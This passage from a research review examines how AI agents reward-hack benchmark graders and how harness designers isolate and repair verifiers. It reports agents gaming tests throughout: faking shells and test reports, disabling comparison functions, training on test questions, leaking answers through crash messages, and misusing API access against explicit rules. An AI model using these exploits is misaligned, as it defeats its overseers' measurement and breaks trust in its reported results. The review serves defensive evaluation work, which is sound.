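After repair, the number of hackable tasks fell by more than half in only the last four benchmarks in the table, and AgentBench's result makes the repair look more effective than it was. The original exploit worked on AgentBench's database tasks, which the repair did secure. The new exploit worked on 135 tasks, all of them operating-system tasks that the original had not affected.

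Many of the failed repairs blocked one form of cheating but left the harness trusting what the agent controlled. On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejected any patch that touched a list of configuration files. BenchJack put similar code in an ordinary project file, where it ran as soon as the tests loaded the project. On SkillsBench, the clean-up deleted suspicious replacement programs only if they were small, to avoid removing real ones, so BenchJack padded its programs with comments until they were too big to be deleted. On OSWorld, the repair required an agent to take three other actions before it could pass an impossible task by giving up, so BenchJack waited three times first.

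After the repair, the Terminal-Bench harness printed a secret random code before and after the test results and ignored everything outside the two codes, so a fake report printed elsewhere would not count. But the agent controlled the shell that ran the tests, and could replace it with one that wrote a fake report between the codes.

FrontierSWE's result is weaker evidence than it looks because BenchJack couldn't download the real task containers and ran most tasks in stand-ins without the usual files. On several tasks, the grading script stopped before reaching the new clean-up code. Still, the clean-up failed where it did run, because it accepted a copy of the Python interpreter that the agent had set aside.

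### Why isolation decides the outcome

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader's data came from a user account, process or container separate from the agent's. If the agent has full control of the container where grading happens, it can replace or work around any repair made inside that container.

SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified have the same kind of tasks, so comparing them shows the effect of Pro's repair. The repair moved the program that reads the test results out of the container, made the agent's workspace read-only during grading and cut the internet connection. The new exploit passed 23% of Pro's tasks, compared with 80% of Verified's. It worked on Python projects, where PyTest still loaded configuration files from subfolders, but on none of the 465 tasks in other languages.

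Wang and colleagues noticed this pattern after the experiment, across only ten benchmarks. MLE-bench shows the pattern's limits. The repair isolated the grader by keeping the private answers out of the agent's container, but the test questions still carried their original identifiers, so an agent with internet access could look up the answers in the public data.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of repair and attack for three rounds on the four benchmarks where one repair had worked best. The share of hackable tasks fell with every round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on OSWorld and WebArena. Because they picked benchmarks that had already responded well, the experiment doesn't show that repetition can fix a badly isolated harness, and the single-round results suggest that it can't. The same coding agent also played attacker and defender, so it may have missed the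 same flaws in both roles.

### The attack-and-repair loop

BenchJack attacks and repairs a whole benchmark at a time. Zhong and colleagues automated this cycle for single tasks in June 2026. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added verifier separation and stricter checks.

In the June version, a model first tries to solve the task honestly, and the loop drops any task that it can't solve in four attempts. Each round then has three steps:

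1. **Attack.** A model tries to pass without doing the task. It has three attempts, and after a failure it receives a summary of what went wrong. If all three fail, the loop declares the task robust and stops.
2. **Repair.** Another model reads an account of the successful exploit and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. If it concludes that the attacker solved the task honestly, it can leave the verifier alone.
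3. **Check.** A third model attempts the task honestly against the repaired verifier. If it passes, the repair stands, and the next attack targets the new version. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and shows the failure to the repairing model.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. The attacker can read the verifier's code in the first eight but not in the last two.

"Robust" means only that one model failed three times in a row to break the verifier. In one KernelBench configuration, a blind attacker stopped finding exploits so early that the loop declared the task robust after two rounds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated on that verifier just as often as on the original, in 61% of blind attempts and 44% of hinted ones.

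### Sharing repairs between tasks

All the KernelBench tasks use the same timer, so a hundred separate loops would each have to find and repair the same weakness in it. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave the loops a shared pool of repairs. When a repairing model writes a general fix, it adds the fix to the pool, and the loops on other tasks adopt it in their next round instead of attacking. After each such round, a loop must run its own attack, so that it doesn't rely only on the other loops' work.

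On 100 KernelBench tasks, the pool collected 171 changes from 45 tasks. Zhong and colleagues then examined the verifier for task 001, square matrix multiplication. It contained 15 of the changes, all from 13 other tasks. One ran the reference program and the submission in separate processes, which stops the submission from slowing the reference down. Others protected the timer and made the random test inputs unpredictable.

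### The June results

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a small model, attacked and repaired the KernelBench verifier. To test the result, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploits from public reports and gave each one as a hint to the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The original verifier accepted 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 133 submissions, and the final one accepted none. The success rate of blind attacks fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Opus 4.7.

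Source access and the pool each improved the basic loop, judging by the hinted attacks. These attacks succeeded 52% of the time with neither, 6% with the pool alone, 2% with source access alone and 0% with both.

These results come from task 001 only, although the other tasks use the same scoring code. Zhong and colleagues also generated just one set of submissions and scored it against every version of the verifier. They argue that a blind attacker, which gets no feedback, would submit the same things regardless of the verifier. That is reasonable for blind attacks, but it doesn't cover an attacker that has read the repaired code. In October, a source-aware Opus 5 still cheated on most of the KernelBench tasks that the newer loop had repaired.

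Terminal-Bench was harder because its tasks have less in common. On 77 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks passed in 39% of attempts before the loop and 17% afterwards. The share of tasks where at least one of three attempts passed fell from 56% to 30%. Excluding passes that were honest solutions, the rate per attempt fell from 31.5% to 12.7%. The legitimate pass rate also dropped, from 76% to 65%, so part of the improvement came from the verifier accepting fewer solutions of every kind.

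The success rate of hinted attacks fell only from 50% to 39%. The hints were the eight exploits that people had devised for Harbor, and these exploits work when grading happens in the agent's own container, as it still did in the June loop. The most effective exploit succeeded in 73% of attempts, down from 87%.

The verifiers became easier to cheat in one configuration, in which the loop's attacker worked blind and the tasks shared repairs. Hinted attacks that the judge confirmed as hacks rose from 43% to 51% of attempts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the repairs had added new shell commands, which the exploits could take over. A repair is itself scoring code that nobody has reviewed yet.

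### Grading in a separate container

The October loop begins by moving the grader out of the agent's reach. Zeng and colleagues run the reference solution in a throwaway container and record which files it changes, to list the outputs the verifier needs. The harness then builds a clean container from the task's original image, copies in only the listed files and grades there. A fake shell or a leftover program in the agent's container no longer affects the grade.

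The list of files an agent can send to the verifier starts broad, usually including the whole working folder, so the agent can still send files the verifier shouldn't receive. The repairing model can therefore edit both the list and the verifier.

Every repair must also pass three checks. A model compares the code before and after the repair, and rejects repairs that weaken a test or change what counts as finishing the task. The harness then replays all the honest solutions collected so far, and each must still pass. Finally, a model that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution attempts the task from scratch. If its solution passes, Zeng and colleagues add it to the collection, so a repair that wrongly rejects honest solutions is less likely to pass the replay check in later rounds.

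OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, did the attacking and repairing for up to 15 rounds. Three stronger models then attacked the results, with three attempts per task and kind of attack. These are the rates per attempt for the strongest attacker, Claude Opus 5:

| State of the harness | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Source-aware attacks | Legitimate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
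| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| After separation | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separation alone stopped more than half of the successful blind attacks and most of the hinted ones, without making honest solutions fail more often. It did almost nothing against an attacker who could read the verifier, because that attacker can cheat through the files the verifier has to accept.

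In about five rounds, the loop also dealt with most of what blind attackers can find. Attacks that used the source code were still becoming less successful at the end, but slowly. After 15 rounds, Opus 5 could cheat on 71.6% of the tasks when given the code and three attempts, compared with 17.6% when blind. The higher figure probably matters more for a public benchmark, since any agent may have read its code.

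The other two attackers were less successful against the final verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7.8% of blind attempts and 49.3% of source-aware attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.2% and 40.2%. Sol also judged which passes, including its own, were hacks.

The 102 tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and hack, so the starting rates don't describe Terminal-Bench as a whole. Zeng and colleagues do, however, revise the earlier blind audit's count of hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, from the 13 reported in the June paper to 47 of 89.

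The loop achieved less on 155 automatically generated tasks from SETA. Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1% of attempts, and its legitimate pass rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's legitimate pass rate fell further, from 92.5% to 84.5%.

### What each part of the loop contributes

Zeng and colleagues reran the Terminal-Bench loop with one part missing at a time. They also tried a single large repair, in which Luna collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated harness and the repairing model dealt with them all at once. The table again gives Opus 5's rates per attempt.

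| Version of the procedure | Blind attacks | Hinted attacks | Source-aware attacks | Legitimate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Attacker can't read the verifier | 25.8% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Output list can't change | 24.2% | 14.1% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| No separation | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| No replay of honest solutions | 9.5% | 4.9% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
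| No fresh honest attempt | 9.8% | 5.2% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
| No review of the repair | 13.7% | 7.8% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| None of the three checks | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| Single repair, with checks | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, without checks | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% | 83.0% |

Separation matters most. Without it, publicly known exploits still worked in 82% of attempts after 15 rounds of repair, which agrees with BenchJack's results on badly isolated benchmarks. Source access matters nearly as much. When Luna attacked without it, the final verifiers resisted source-aware attacks little better than separation alone had. Running the loop without source access also cost about a third as much, probably because Luna stopped finding exploits early.

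The figures for the individual checks are harder to interpret. Each rate is based on about 306 attempts, so a gap of a few points could be chance. Dropping the fresh honest attempt raised the success rate of source-aware attacks by ten points and left the legitimate pass rate unchanged, although that check is meant to protect honest work. Perhaps feedback from failed attempts helps the repairing model make better repairs, or perhaps the loop happened to go differently that time.

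The single repair did worse than the loop against every kind of attack. With the checks, it kept honest solutions passing but stopped few attacks that separation had not already stopped. Without the checks, it stopped more attacks, but the pass rate for honest solutions fell ten points. The loop cost $152.59 in recorded model fees for 105 tasks and the single repair $25.41, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in computing may explain some of the gap in results. Still, the loop cost only about $1.45 per task, so few designers would choose the single repair to save money.

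### How one task was broken again and again

Extra rounds of attack found a flaw in the grader for a SWE-bench task that asks the agent to correct a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. After being separated from the agent, the grader ran in a clean container but still received the agent's whole working folder, including the tests, so an agent could substitute its own tests. The repairing model limited the files the grader receives to the one that an honest solution changes, and added tests to the grader itself.

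The verifier still had to run the submitted file to test it, and the next exploits all abused that. The tests compared results using a function from NumPy, a common numerical library, and the submitted code disabled that function so that every comparison succeeded. The repairing model then wrote its own comparison function, but the submitted code found it while the tests were running and overwrote it. The repairing model responded by writing the comparisons directly into the tests.

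Once the attacker could no longer reach the comparisons, it returned made-up answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests and ended the run early. The repairing model then made the verifier compute the correct answers independently and require every test to have finished.

The single repair for the same task also added tests that belong to the verifier, but those tests still relied on NumPy's comparison function. Opus 5, with access to the code, cheated in all three attempts on that version and in none of its attempts on the loop's final version. The weakness in NumPy's function became the easiest way to cheat only after the earlier repair, so a collection of attacks on the unrepaired harness could easily miss it.

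A SETA task about managing other programs went through a similar sequence without any attack on the test software. The agent has to repair a manager that asks its worker programs to stop, waits, and then forces any still running to stop. Luna first faked the log entries that workers leave when they stop. Once the verifier watched the real programs, Luna's manager changed the worker that ignored stop requests so that it stopped when asked. Later it launched fake workers under the real workers' names, and then wrote replacement workers that behaved as the tests expected. The last repair ran the manager under an account that couldn't alter the workers. Opus 5's source-aware attacks went from three successes in three attempts to none, and its honest attempts always passed.

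### Repairs that are too tight

The easiest way to stop cheating is to reject more work, so the repairing model tends to make the tests too strict. On a Terminal-Bench task about correcting a statistical program, the model added a test that compared one step of the calculation with a reference. The test caught agents that faked the program's convergence, but it also failed honest solutions that used a slightly different but acceptable formula.

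A much worse case occurred on KernelBench in June because Zhong and colleagues, to save money, checked repairs only against the reference solution. The reference never uses the standard function for loading custom GPU code, although the task instructions show it and most honest solutions rely on it. A repair meant to stop submissions from inspecting the verifier also disabled this function. The reference still passed, but the final verifier rejected every honest submission from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7.

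The repairing model caught the problem only once, in round 11, when it tested a typical solution on its own initiative, saw it fail and narrowed the repair. But other tasks' loops had left the broad version in the shared pool, which spreads bad repairs as efficiently as good ones, and the model copied that version back in each of the next two rounds.

Zhong and colleagues then showed the repairing model an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The legitimate pass rate recovered to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and known exploits still failed. The headline 0% for KernelBench was measured on this relaxed verifier, so it is a real result. The verifier from round 5, however, had seemed secure mainly because it rejected nearly everything. Before the same relaxation, it let through 5% of Gemini's hinted attacks and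 none of its blind ones. Afterwards, it let through 41% and 61%, respectively.

Replaying known solutions helps, but it covers only approaches someone has already tried. On one Terminal-Bench task, the agent writes a command-line program that classifies images. A repair let only listed files reach the grader, and all 11 collected solutions still passed. A model making a fresh attempt then split its program into two files, one of which was not on the list, so its honest solution failed. The loop rejected the repair and reported the missing file. The repairing model then added the file to the list and kept the new checks against cheating.

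### Tasks that no verifier can score as they stand

Sometimes the verifier can't get the evidence that would distinguish honest work from cheating. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times before deleting it. From inside the container, a file that was overwritten and deleted looks the same as one that was only deleted. To tell the difference, a verifier would need access to the underlying disk, which the container doesn't provide.

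In another task, the agent has to identify suspicious internet addresses by capturing an application's network traffic. One agent read the addresses in the application's source code instead. The verifier receives a report with the right addresses either way. The designer could remove the source code from the container, or decide that reading it is a fair method and change the instructions.

Other designs need new data or a rearranged harness. MLE-bench would need test questions that nobody can match to the public data, and FrontierSWE would need a separate container for its verifier. BenchJack's loop stops when it reaches a flaw that needs this kind of change. If it continued, it would keep adding checks for traces left by cheating, and some honest solutions would leave the same traces.

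## What changes when the agent is doing AI research?

A bug fix passes its tests or fails them, and the developers' own fix shows what a good answer looks like. In a research task, the agent usually has to improve a number, such as a model's accuracy, and nobody knows beforehand how far it can improve without cheating. Some of these numbers have no upper limit. A speedup of 93,862 times on KernelBench was implausible enough to notice, but a cheat that raises accuracy from 40% to 55% looks like a good result.

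Research runs also last for hours and need wide permissions. An agent that trains models has to install software, download data and measure its own progress, so designers tend to give it access to the internet, the scoring script and sometimes the test questions. Several items on the design checklists, such as restricting internet access, interfere with the research.

### METR's research tasks

In June 2025, METR counted reward hacks in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks with human results for comparison. METR found and catalogued hacks with simple automatic checks of the models' written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the models knew users did not want this behaviour and did it anyway.

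Clearer rules may not do much to reduce reward hacking, and the evidence is mixed. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a software engineer's one-week replication, found that o3 hacked all ten runs on one task, but only three of ten after a change to the instruction. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a larger test, with optional shortcuts planted in three machine-learning tasks. Model judges classed 60.2% of runs as reward hacking under the basic prompt and 54.0% when the prompt included a validation rule. More than half of that drop came from one model, GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's model hacked slightly more often with the rule than without it.

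METR has since changed its tasks as well as its monitoring. In January, METR (2026) revised the wider suite behind its time horizons, removing 15 of the 170 tasks and updating 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to reward-hack, or the scoring function had errors. METR detected the high rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol five months later, on this revised suite, so fixing the known loopholes evidently left others that a stronger model could find.

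### Protecting the script and the data

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested two protections, separately and together, on three small tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. The evaluation script was in the agent's workspace, and an agent could cheat by editing it or by letting its training code read the test data. A scripted attacker tried both in 120 runs for each protection and each of two language models, and the result was the same every time.

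| Protection | Editing the script | Training on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Score comes from an outside copy of the script | Fails | Succeeds |
| Training code can't open the test files | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents with an ordinary prompt to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data. Their edits always worked when the score came from the agent's copy of the evaluation script, and never when it came from an outside copy. Using the outside copy added 25–31% to the median running time for these agents, but only about 2% for a control agent that changed nothing.

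The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The language models were TinyLlama and an early 7-billion-parameter Qwen, both far weaker than the models companies now use for research. Any edit to the evaluation script also counted as an attempt. The rate was 50% for both models, and two agent set-ups supplied equal numbers of runs, so perhaps one set-up always edited the script and the other never did.

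Stronger agents cheat through the data much more. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small "base" model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each agent worked on all 28 combinations of four base models and seven public benchmarks. Written rules were the main protection for the scoring, and a model judge inspected the agent's code after the run. If the judge found cheating, the run got the base model's original score.

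| Part of the scoring | Protection | What an agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code | An instruction not to change it | In an early version with a simpler prompt, a Codex agent edited the evaluation framework to inflate its scores |
| Test questions | An instruction not to train on them, and the judge | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a science test, repeated ten times |
| Starting model | An instruction to use only the base model, and the judge | Kimi K2.5 submitted a ready-made, instruction-trained model after its own attempts failed |
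| Paid access to the OpenAI model that grades some answers | An instruction to use it only for grading | GPT-5.1 Codex Max used it to write training data |
| Format of the questions put to the model | The script picks it from the model's declared type | Gemini 3 Pro changed the declared type to get another format, and told the user |

GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the rule about the OpenAI access early in its run. It broke the rule hours later, after several failed attempts at training. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. A rule in the prompt can therefore weaken over a long run, whereas a limit enforced by the harness doesn't depend on the model remembering it.

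In a later, larger audit, the judge raised 23 flags for training on test data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of them in 84 runs and had the highest average score. In one case it renamed the functions in copied test problems but kept the logic and the test cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no flags, so a capable agent doesn't have to cheat to do well.

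An outside copy of the evaluation script would have stopped none of the 23, because it would have correctly measured how well a model did on questions it had already seen. Hiding the test files would not have been enough either, because the benchmarks are public and the agents had unrestricted internet access. The designers would need new questions, as with MLE-bench.

Rank and colleagues introduced the judge partly in response to the edited evaluation framework, but its published instructions cover only the training data and the choice of model, not edits to the scoring code or misuse of the OpenAI access. Rank and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge may flag honest runs and miss dishonest ones.

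The best result in the paper shows why that matters. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 89% on BFCL, a test of whether a model can turn a request into a correct command for a tool. Google's own instruction-trained version scores 67%. Rank and colleagues attribute the gap to Google training a general assistant while the agent trained for one test, which is plausible. But the same agent trained three of the four base models on BFCL's test data, apparently because the dataset's publishers had put the test questions in a file labelled "train". The judge presumably cleared the 89% run, since a flagged run would have received the untrained model's score, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the judge was right.

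Later agents also beat the official models on this benchmark. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different base model's BFCL score to 93.5%, against 84% for the official version. Its average over the seven benchmarks was 36.5%, against 44.8% for the official model. In March, Rank and colleagues' best agent had averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official models, though over four base models. If these results were achieved without cheating, a designer who treats any score above the official model's as cheating would soon be rejecting a lot of honest work.

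### Testing a harness that models won't attack

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a different kind of research, building other agents. The tested agent has 12 or 24 hours to write a program that uses a fixed language model to solve mathematics, science or coding problems. It can measure its progress on development questions as it works, but its score comes from a separate test set. The agent works in one container. A second container holds the answers, runs the submitted program, and passes the program's requests to the language model through a proxy that enforces the usage limits. After each run, an auditing agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the code and logs for signs of cheating.

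Lu and colleagues wanted to check the defences and the auditor before reporting any scores, so they first told models directly to find and exploit weaknesses in the harness. The models refused almost every time. The prompts in BenchJack and in Zhong and colleagues' work gave the attacker a legitimate reason to look for weaknesses, which may explain why those models cooperated.

Lu and colleagues made the task infeasible by withholding the credential that the submitted program needs to call its language model. The agent clearly broke the rules in seven of eight runs, and in one it produced a valid program anyway. The auditor gave the same verdict as a human annotator on all eight.

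Eight verdicts are too few to measure the auditor's accuracy well. An auditor that agrees with people only 69% of the time would still match all eight about once in twenty tries. Only one run was clean, so an auditor that called every run a cheat would have matched seven, and the test gives almost no information about false alarms. Taking away the credential also encourages one kind of cheating, finding another way to call a model. A good record on those cases doesn't show whether the auditor would notice test questions with changed names.

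In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues ran each of 39 combinations of agent and subject three times, and the auditor flagged five of the 117 runs. They report that none of the five raised its test score, so they kept those scores in the averages.

A more instructive flaw appeared during the benchmark's development. Whenever a submitted program crashed, the evaluation service returned the full error message, on the assumption that it would describe an error. But the agent controlled what went into the message. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote programs that crashed on purpose and put a question and its answer in the message, and it repeated this until it had collected all 591 development questions for the science task with their answers.

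The attack did not raise test scores, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that the held-out test works. The result does show the value of drawing the two sets from different sources, since the development questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and the test questions from GPQA, another science exam. But in their illustration, the data that the service sent to the submitted program included the answer. If the service did the same during the final test, a program could have returned the answers it was given. Lu and colleagues describe no run that did this, and they may have fixed the problem, but a reviewer would want to try such a program.

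### Reviewing an invented research task

Suppose a company wants agents to improve a monitor, a small model that reads transcripts of other agents' work and gives each transcript a suspicion score. The agent has ten hours, a GPU, a starting model and 12,000 labelled transcripts, half of which show sabotage. The task's score is the share of sabotage transcripts that the monitor catches while flagging at most 1% of the harmless ones. In the designer's first draft, the agent's container holds everything, including 2,000 test transcripts, their labels, the scoring script and a key for a stronger model that can write extra training data.

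The designer should move both the test transcripts and their labels out of the agent's environment. If only the labels were hidden, the agent could ask the stronger model to label the test transcripts and train on the result. The agent should submit the trained monitor instead of a file of predictions. A clean container with no internet access then runs the monitor on one transcript at a time and sends the suspicion scores to a separate program, the only one that has the labels. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, by contrast, the submitted program ran in the same container as the answers. If the monitor crashes, the agent learns only that it crashed.

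The agent still needs feedback, so it keeps a copy of the scoring script and 2,000 labelled validation transcripts. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the agent can read one scorer while an isolated evaluator recomputes the result on data the agent can't access. The agent's API key is also removed and replaced with a proxy that allows calls to only one model and counts them.

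The hidden test should run only once per agent, because chance inflates the best of many scores even when nobody cheats. Suppose an agent could submit 200 monitors that each really catch 60% of sabotage. With 1,000 sabotage transcripts in the test set, chance would move each measurement by about 1.5 percentage points. If those errors were independent, the best of the 200 would appear about four points better than it is.

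Before any agent runs, the designer scores some submissions that involve no research:

| Submission | Score if the harness works | What a higher score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same suspicion score for every transcript | 0% | The script mishandles ties |
| No suspicion score for the difficult transcripts | Rejected | The script leaves out missing answers |
| Random suspicion scores | About 1% | The script doesn't enforce the limit on false alarms |
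| The transcript's length as its suspicion score | About 1% | Sabotage transcripts are longer, so a monitor needn't read them |
| The label of the most similar training transcript | Well below a trained monitor | The test set contains near-copies of training transcripts |

The mistake with ties is easy to make. A script could set its threshold at the tenth-highest suspicion score among the 1,000 harmless transcripts and flag everything at or above it. If every transcript has the same score, the script flags them all and reports that the monitor caught 100% of the sabotage.

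The length test finds a different kind of problem, because a monitor that relies on transcript length breaks no rules and accesses nothing it shouldn't. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for checking the boundaries of agent benchmarks, can miss similar problems because a run can respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success. The designer has to repair the data, for example by matching the lengths of sabotage and harmless transcripts.

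Two more submissions test whether the harness distinguishes good work from bad. One is a monitor that an engineer trained honestly, which must get a sensible score. The other is a monitor that the designer trained on the test transcripts, to see how high a score cheating gets and whether the auditor notices.

Then a strong model attacks the harness, both with and without access to the scoring code. Using full research runs for this would be expensive. Rank and colleagues estimate GPU costs of up to about $30 per run, so three attempts on each of their 28 combinations could cost $2,520 before model fees. The designer can save most of that money by giving the attacker a finished monitor, since the attack is on the scoring, not the training.

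Without a reference answer, the designer has to estimate which scores are too good. Suppose careful readers check 200 of the test set's sabotage transcripts and decide that 12, or 6%, show no sabotage. A monitor that judged as well as those readers would flag about 94% of the transcripts labelled as sabotage. A higher score suggests the monitor has learned the labelling mistakes, either from the test set or from training labels with the same bias, so a person should always look at the run.

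That limit would miss a cheat that scores 75%. If the engineer's honest monitor reached 58%, the designer could also have someone read every run that clearly beats it, at least until several honest runs have done so. Another warning sign is a test score more than about seven points above the validation score. Chance would normally produce only about a third of that gap between two sets of this size, but training on the test transcripts could produce all of it.

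Someone should read a random sample of ordinary runs as well as the high-scoring ones. Four of the five runs that the Meta-Agent Challenge's auditor flagged scored 1.7%, 6.0%, 13.5% and 46.8%, all below the human-built agents on the same tasks, so a rule based on high scores would have skipped them.

The designer should also decide in advance how to score a confirmed cheat. METR normally counts it as a failure, and Rank and colleagues give it the untrained model's score, which for this task would be whatever the starting monitor catches. Lu and colleagues kept the original scores because the attempts to cheat had failed. Keeping the score is only safe if the designer can show that the cheating didn't raise it, which for the monitor would mean retraining it without the forbidden data.

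## How much of the exploit space does review find?

A designer who has followed a checklist, had a strong model attack the harness and fixed the exploits it found still cannot directly measure how many remain. Calculating the share of exploits that a review finds requires knowing how many exist, and nobody has a full list for any working harness.

A complete list of a benchmark's exploits would be hard to make. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues point out that the people who could compile one are usually those who wrote the benchmark, and they may have overlooked the flaws that matter. The total also depends on how one counts. Replacing the Python interpreter in Terminal-Bench is one exploit if a single repair stops it everywhere, or 89 if each task counts separately. A weakness that no current model can use may also become an exploit with the next model release.

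Researchers therefore use substitute measures. They count how many known flaws a reviewer rediscovers, compare an early review with later ones, give the attacker more information, or work out what a series of failed attacks can rule out. Most of these measures make review look more thorough than it is.

### Flaws that somebody had already found

Tu and colleagues used a program called BenchGuard to find the 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench that its expert reviewers had missed. For each task, BenchGuard puts the instruction, the reference solution, the verifier and the description of the environment into one prompt and asks a language model to check them against one another. In the basic version, the model reads these materials without running any code.

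Tu and colleagues estimated what BenchGuard misses by testing it against flaws that experts had found independently. They used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics problems. Experts had revised 17 of these tasks after a second review, and Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues. Five language models then audited all 50 tasks, and another model compared their findings with the experts' changes. At least one of the five identified the cause of 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13, and the weakest identified 8. The whole audit cost $14.38.

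Auto Benchmark Audit, from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, does a similar job with a coding agent, which can open files and run commands. In one mode it also reads transcripts of earlier runs. The researchers tested it against repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed for 22 tasks without seeing the audit. They left out four tasks with routine changes and divided the repairs to the other 18 into 21 issues, of which the program found 14.

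| Audit | Known issues | Found exactly | Found at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard on BIXBench, best single model | 24 | 13 | 19 |
| BenchGuard on BIXBench, five models together | 24 | 20 | 23 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit on BIXBench, one model | 24 | 15 | 19 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit on Terminal-Bench 2, one model | 21 | 14 | 17 |

These shares are measured against what other reviewers found, and those reviewers miss things too. All five models flagged a BIXBench reference program that the experts had left alone, which dropped two samples from the data although the instruction never mentioned this. But all five missed an ambiguous "frequency ratio" that the experts had corrected. Tu and colleagues judged that 24 of the models' 272 findings that matched no expert change pointed to likely flaws, and that these 24 covered five separate problems.

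Five models reading only the task materials recovered 11 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, but this result can't be used to measure how much review finds, because the list of defects came from the same auditing process. Tu and colleagues call the list "a confirmed-discovery set, not an independent recall oracle." It shows that expert review missed at least 12 defects, but not how many BenchGuard missed.

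Most of these defects are not exploits. The most common problem on BIXBench was an incomplete instruction, which causes an honest agent to fail. BenchGuard sorts defects into 14 types. One of them, a verifier that checks too little, can let an agent cheat, but no type covers an agent that tampers with the harness. Auto Benchmark Audit also looks for tests that accept wrong answers, but its 21 issues from Terminal-Bench also include unclear instructions and faulty environments. A model that finds most contradictions between an instruction and its tests may still overlook a configuration file that rewrites the test results, so the 83.3% figure does not measure the share of exploits that a review catches.

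### Flaws planted on purpose

Researchers who plant flaws have a complete list of at least those flaws. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants them in the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each task's container has an extra folder that holds the reference solution and the tests, and monitoring software logs every access to them. The agents get the ordinary task, with or without a warning against cheating.

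Every task had the planted flaw, but agents used it in only some of their runs. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs, the open model GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. After a general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts, the rates were 15.9%, 25.0% and 59.8%. An evaluator who did one ordinary run of each task with GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have found the flaw in well under half of them. A reviewer's attacker would presumably find more, because it is told to look for shortcuts.

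The monitoring software records only the use of planted flaws, so an agent that cheated in some other way would count as honest. For this reason, the paper calls its method "sound but not complete" and treats its reported rates of cheating as lower limits.

The same method could test reviewers. Someone would plant a dozen exploits of different kinds in a harness, give it to several review teams and count what each team found. Nobody appears to have done this for scoring code, and the result would depend heavily on the kinds of exploit chosen. The paper compared four models on two other tests of cheating. All four cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions so that only a cheat can pass, but none cheated on more than 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A review team's success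 with one kind of planted exploit may likewise be a poor guide to its success with another.

Software security researchers have come closer to running this experiment. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review the same small web application, which had known vulnerabilities. No developer found all of them. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

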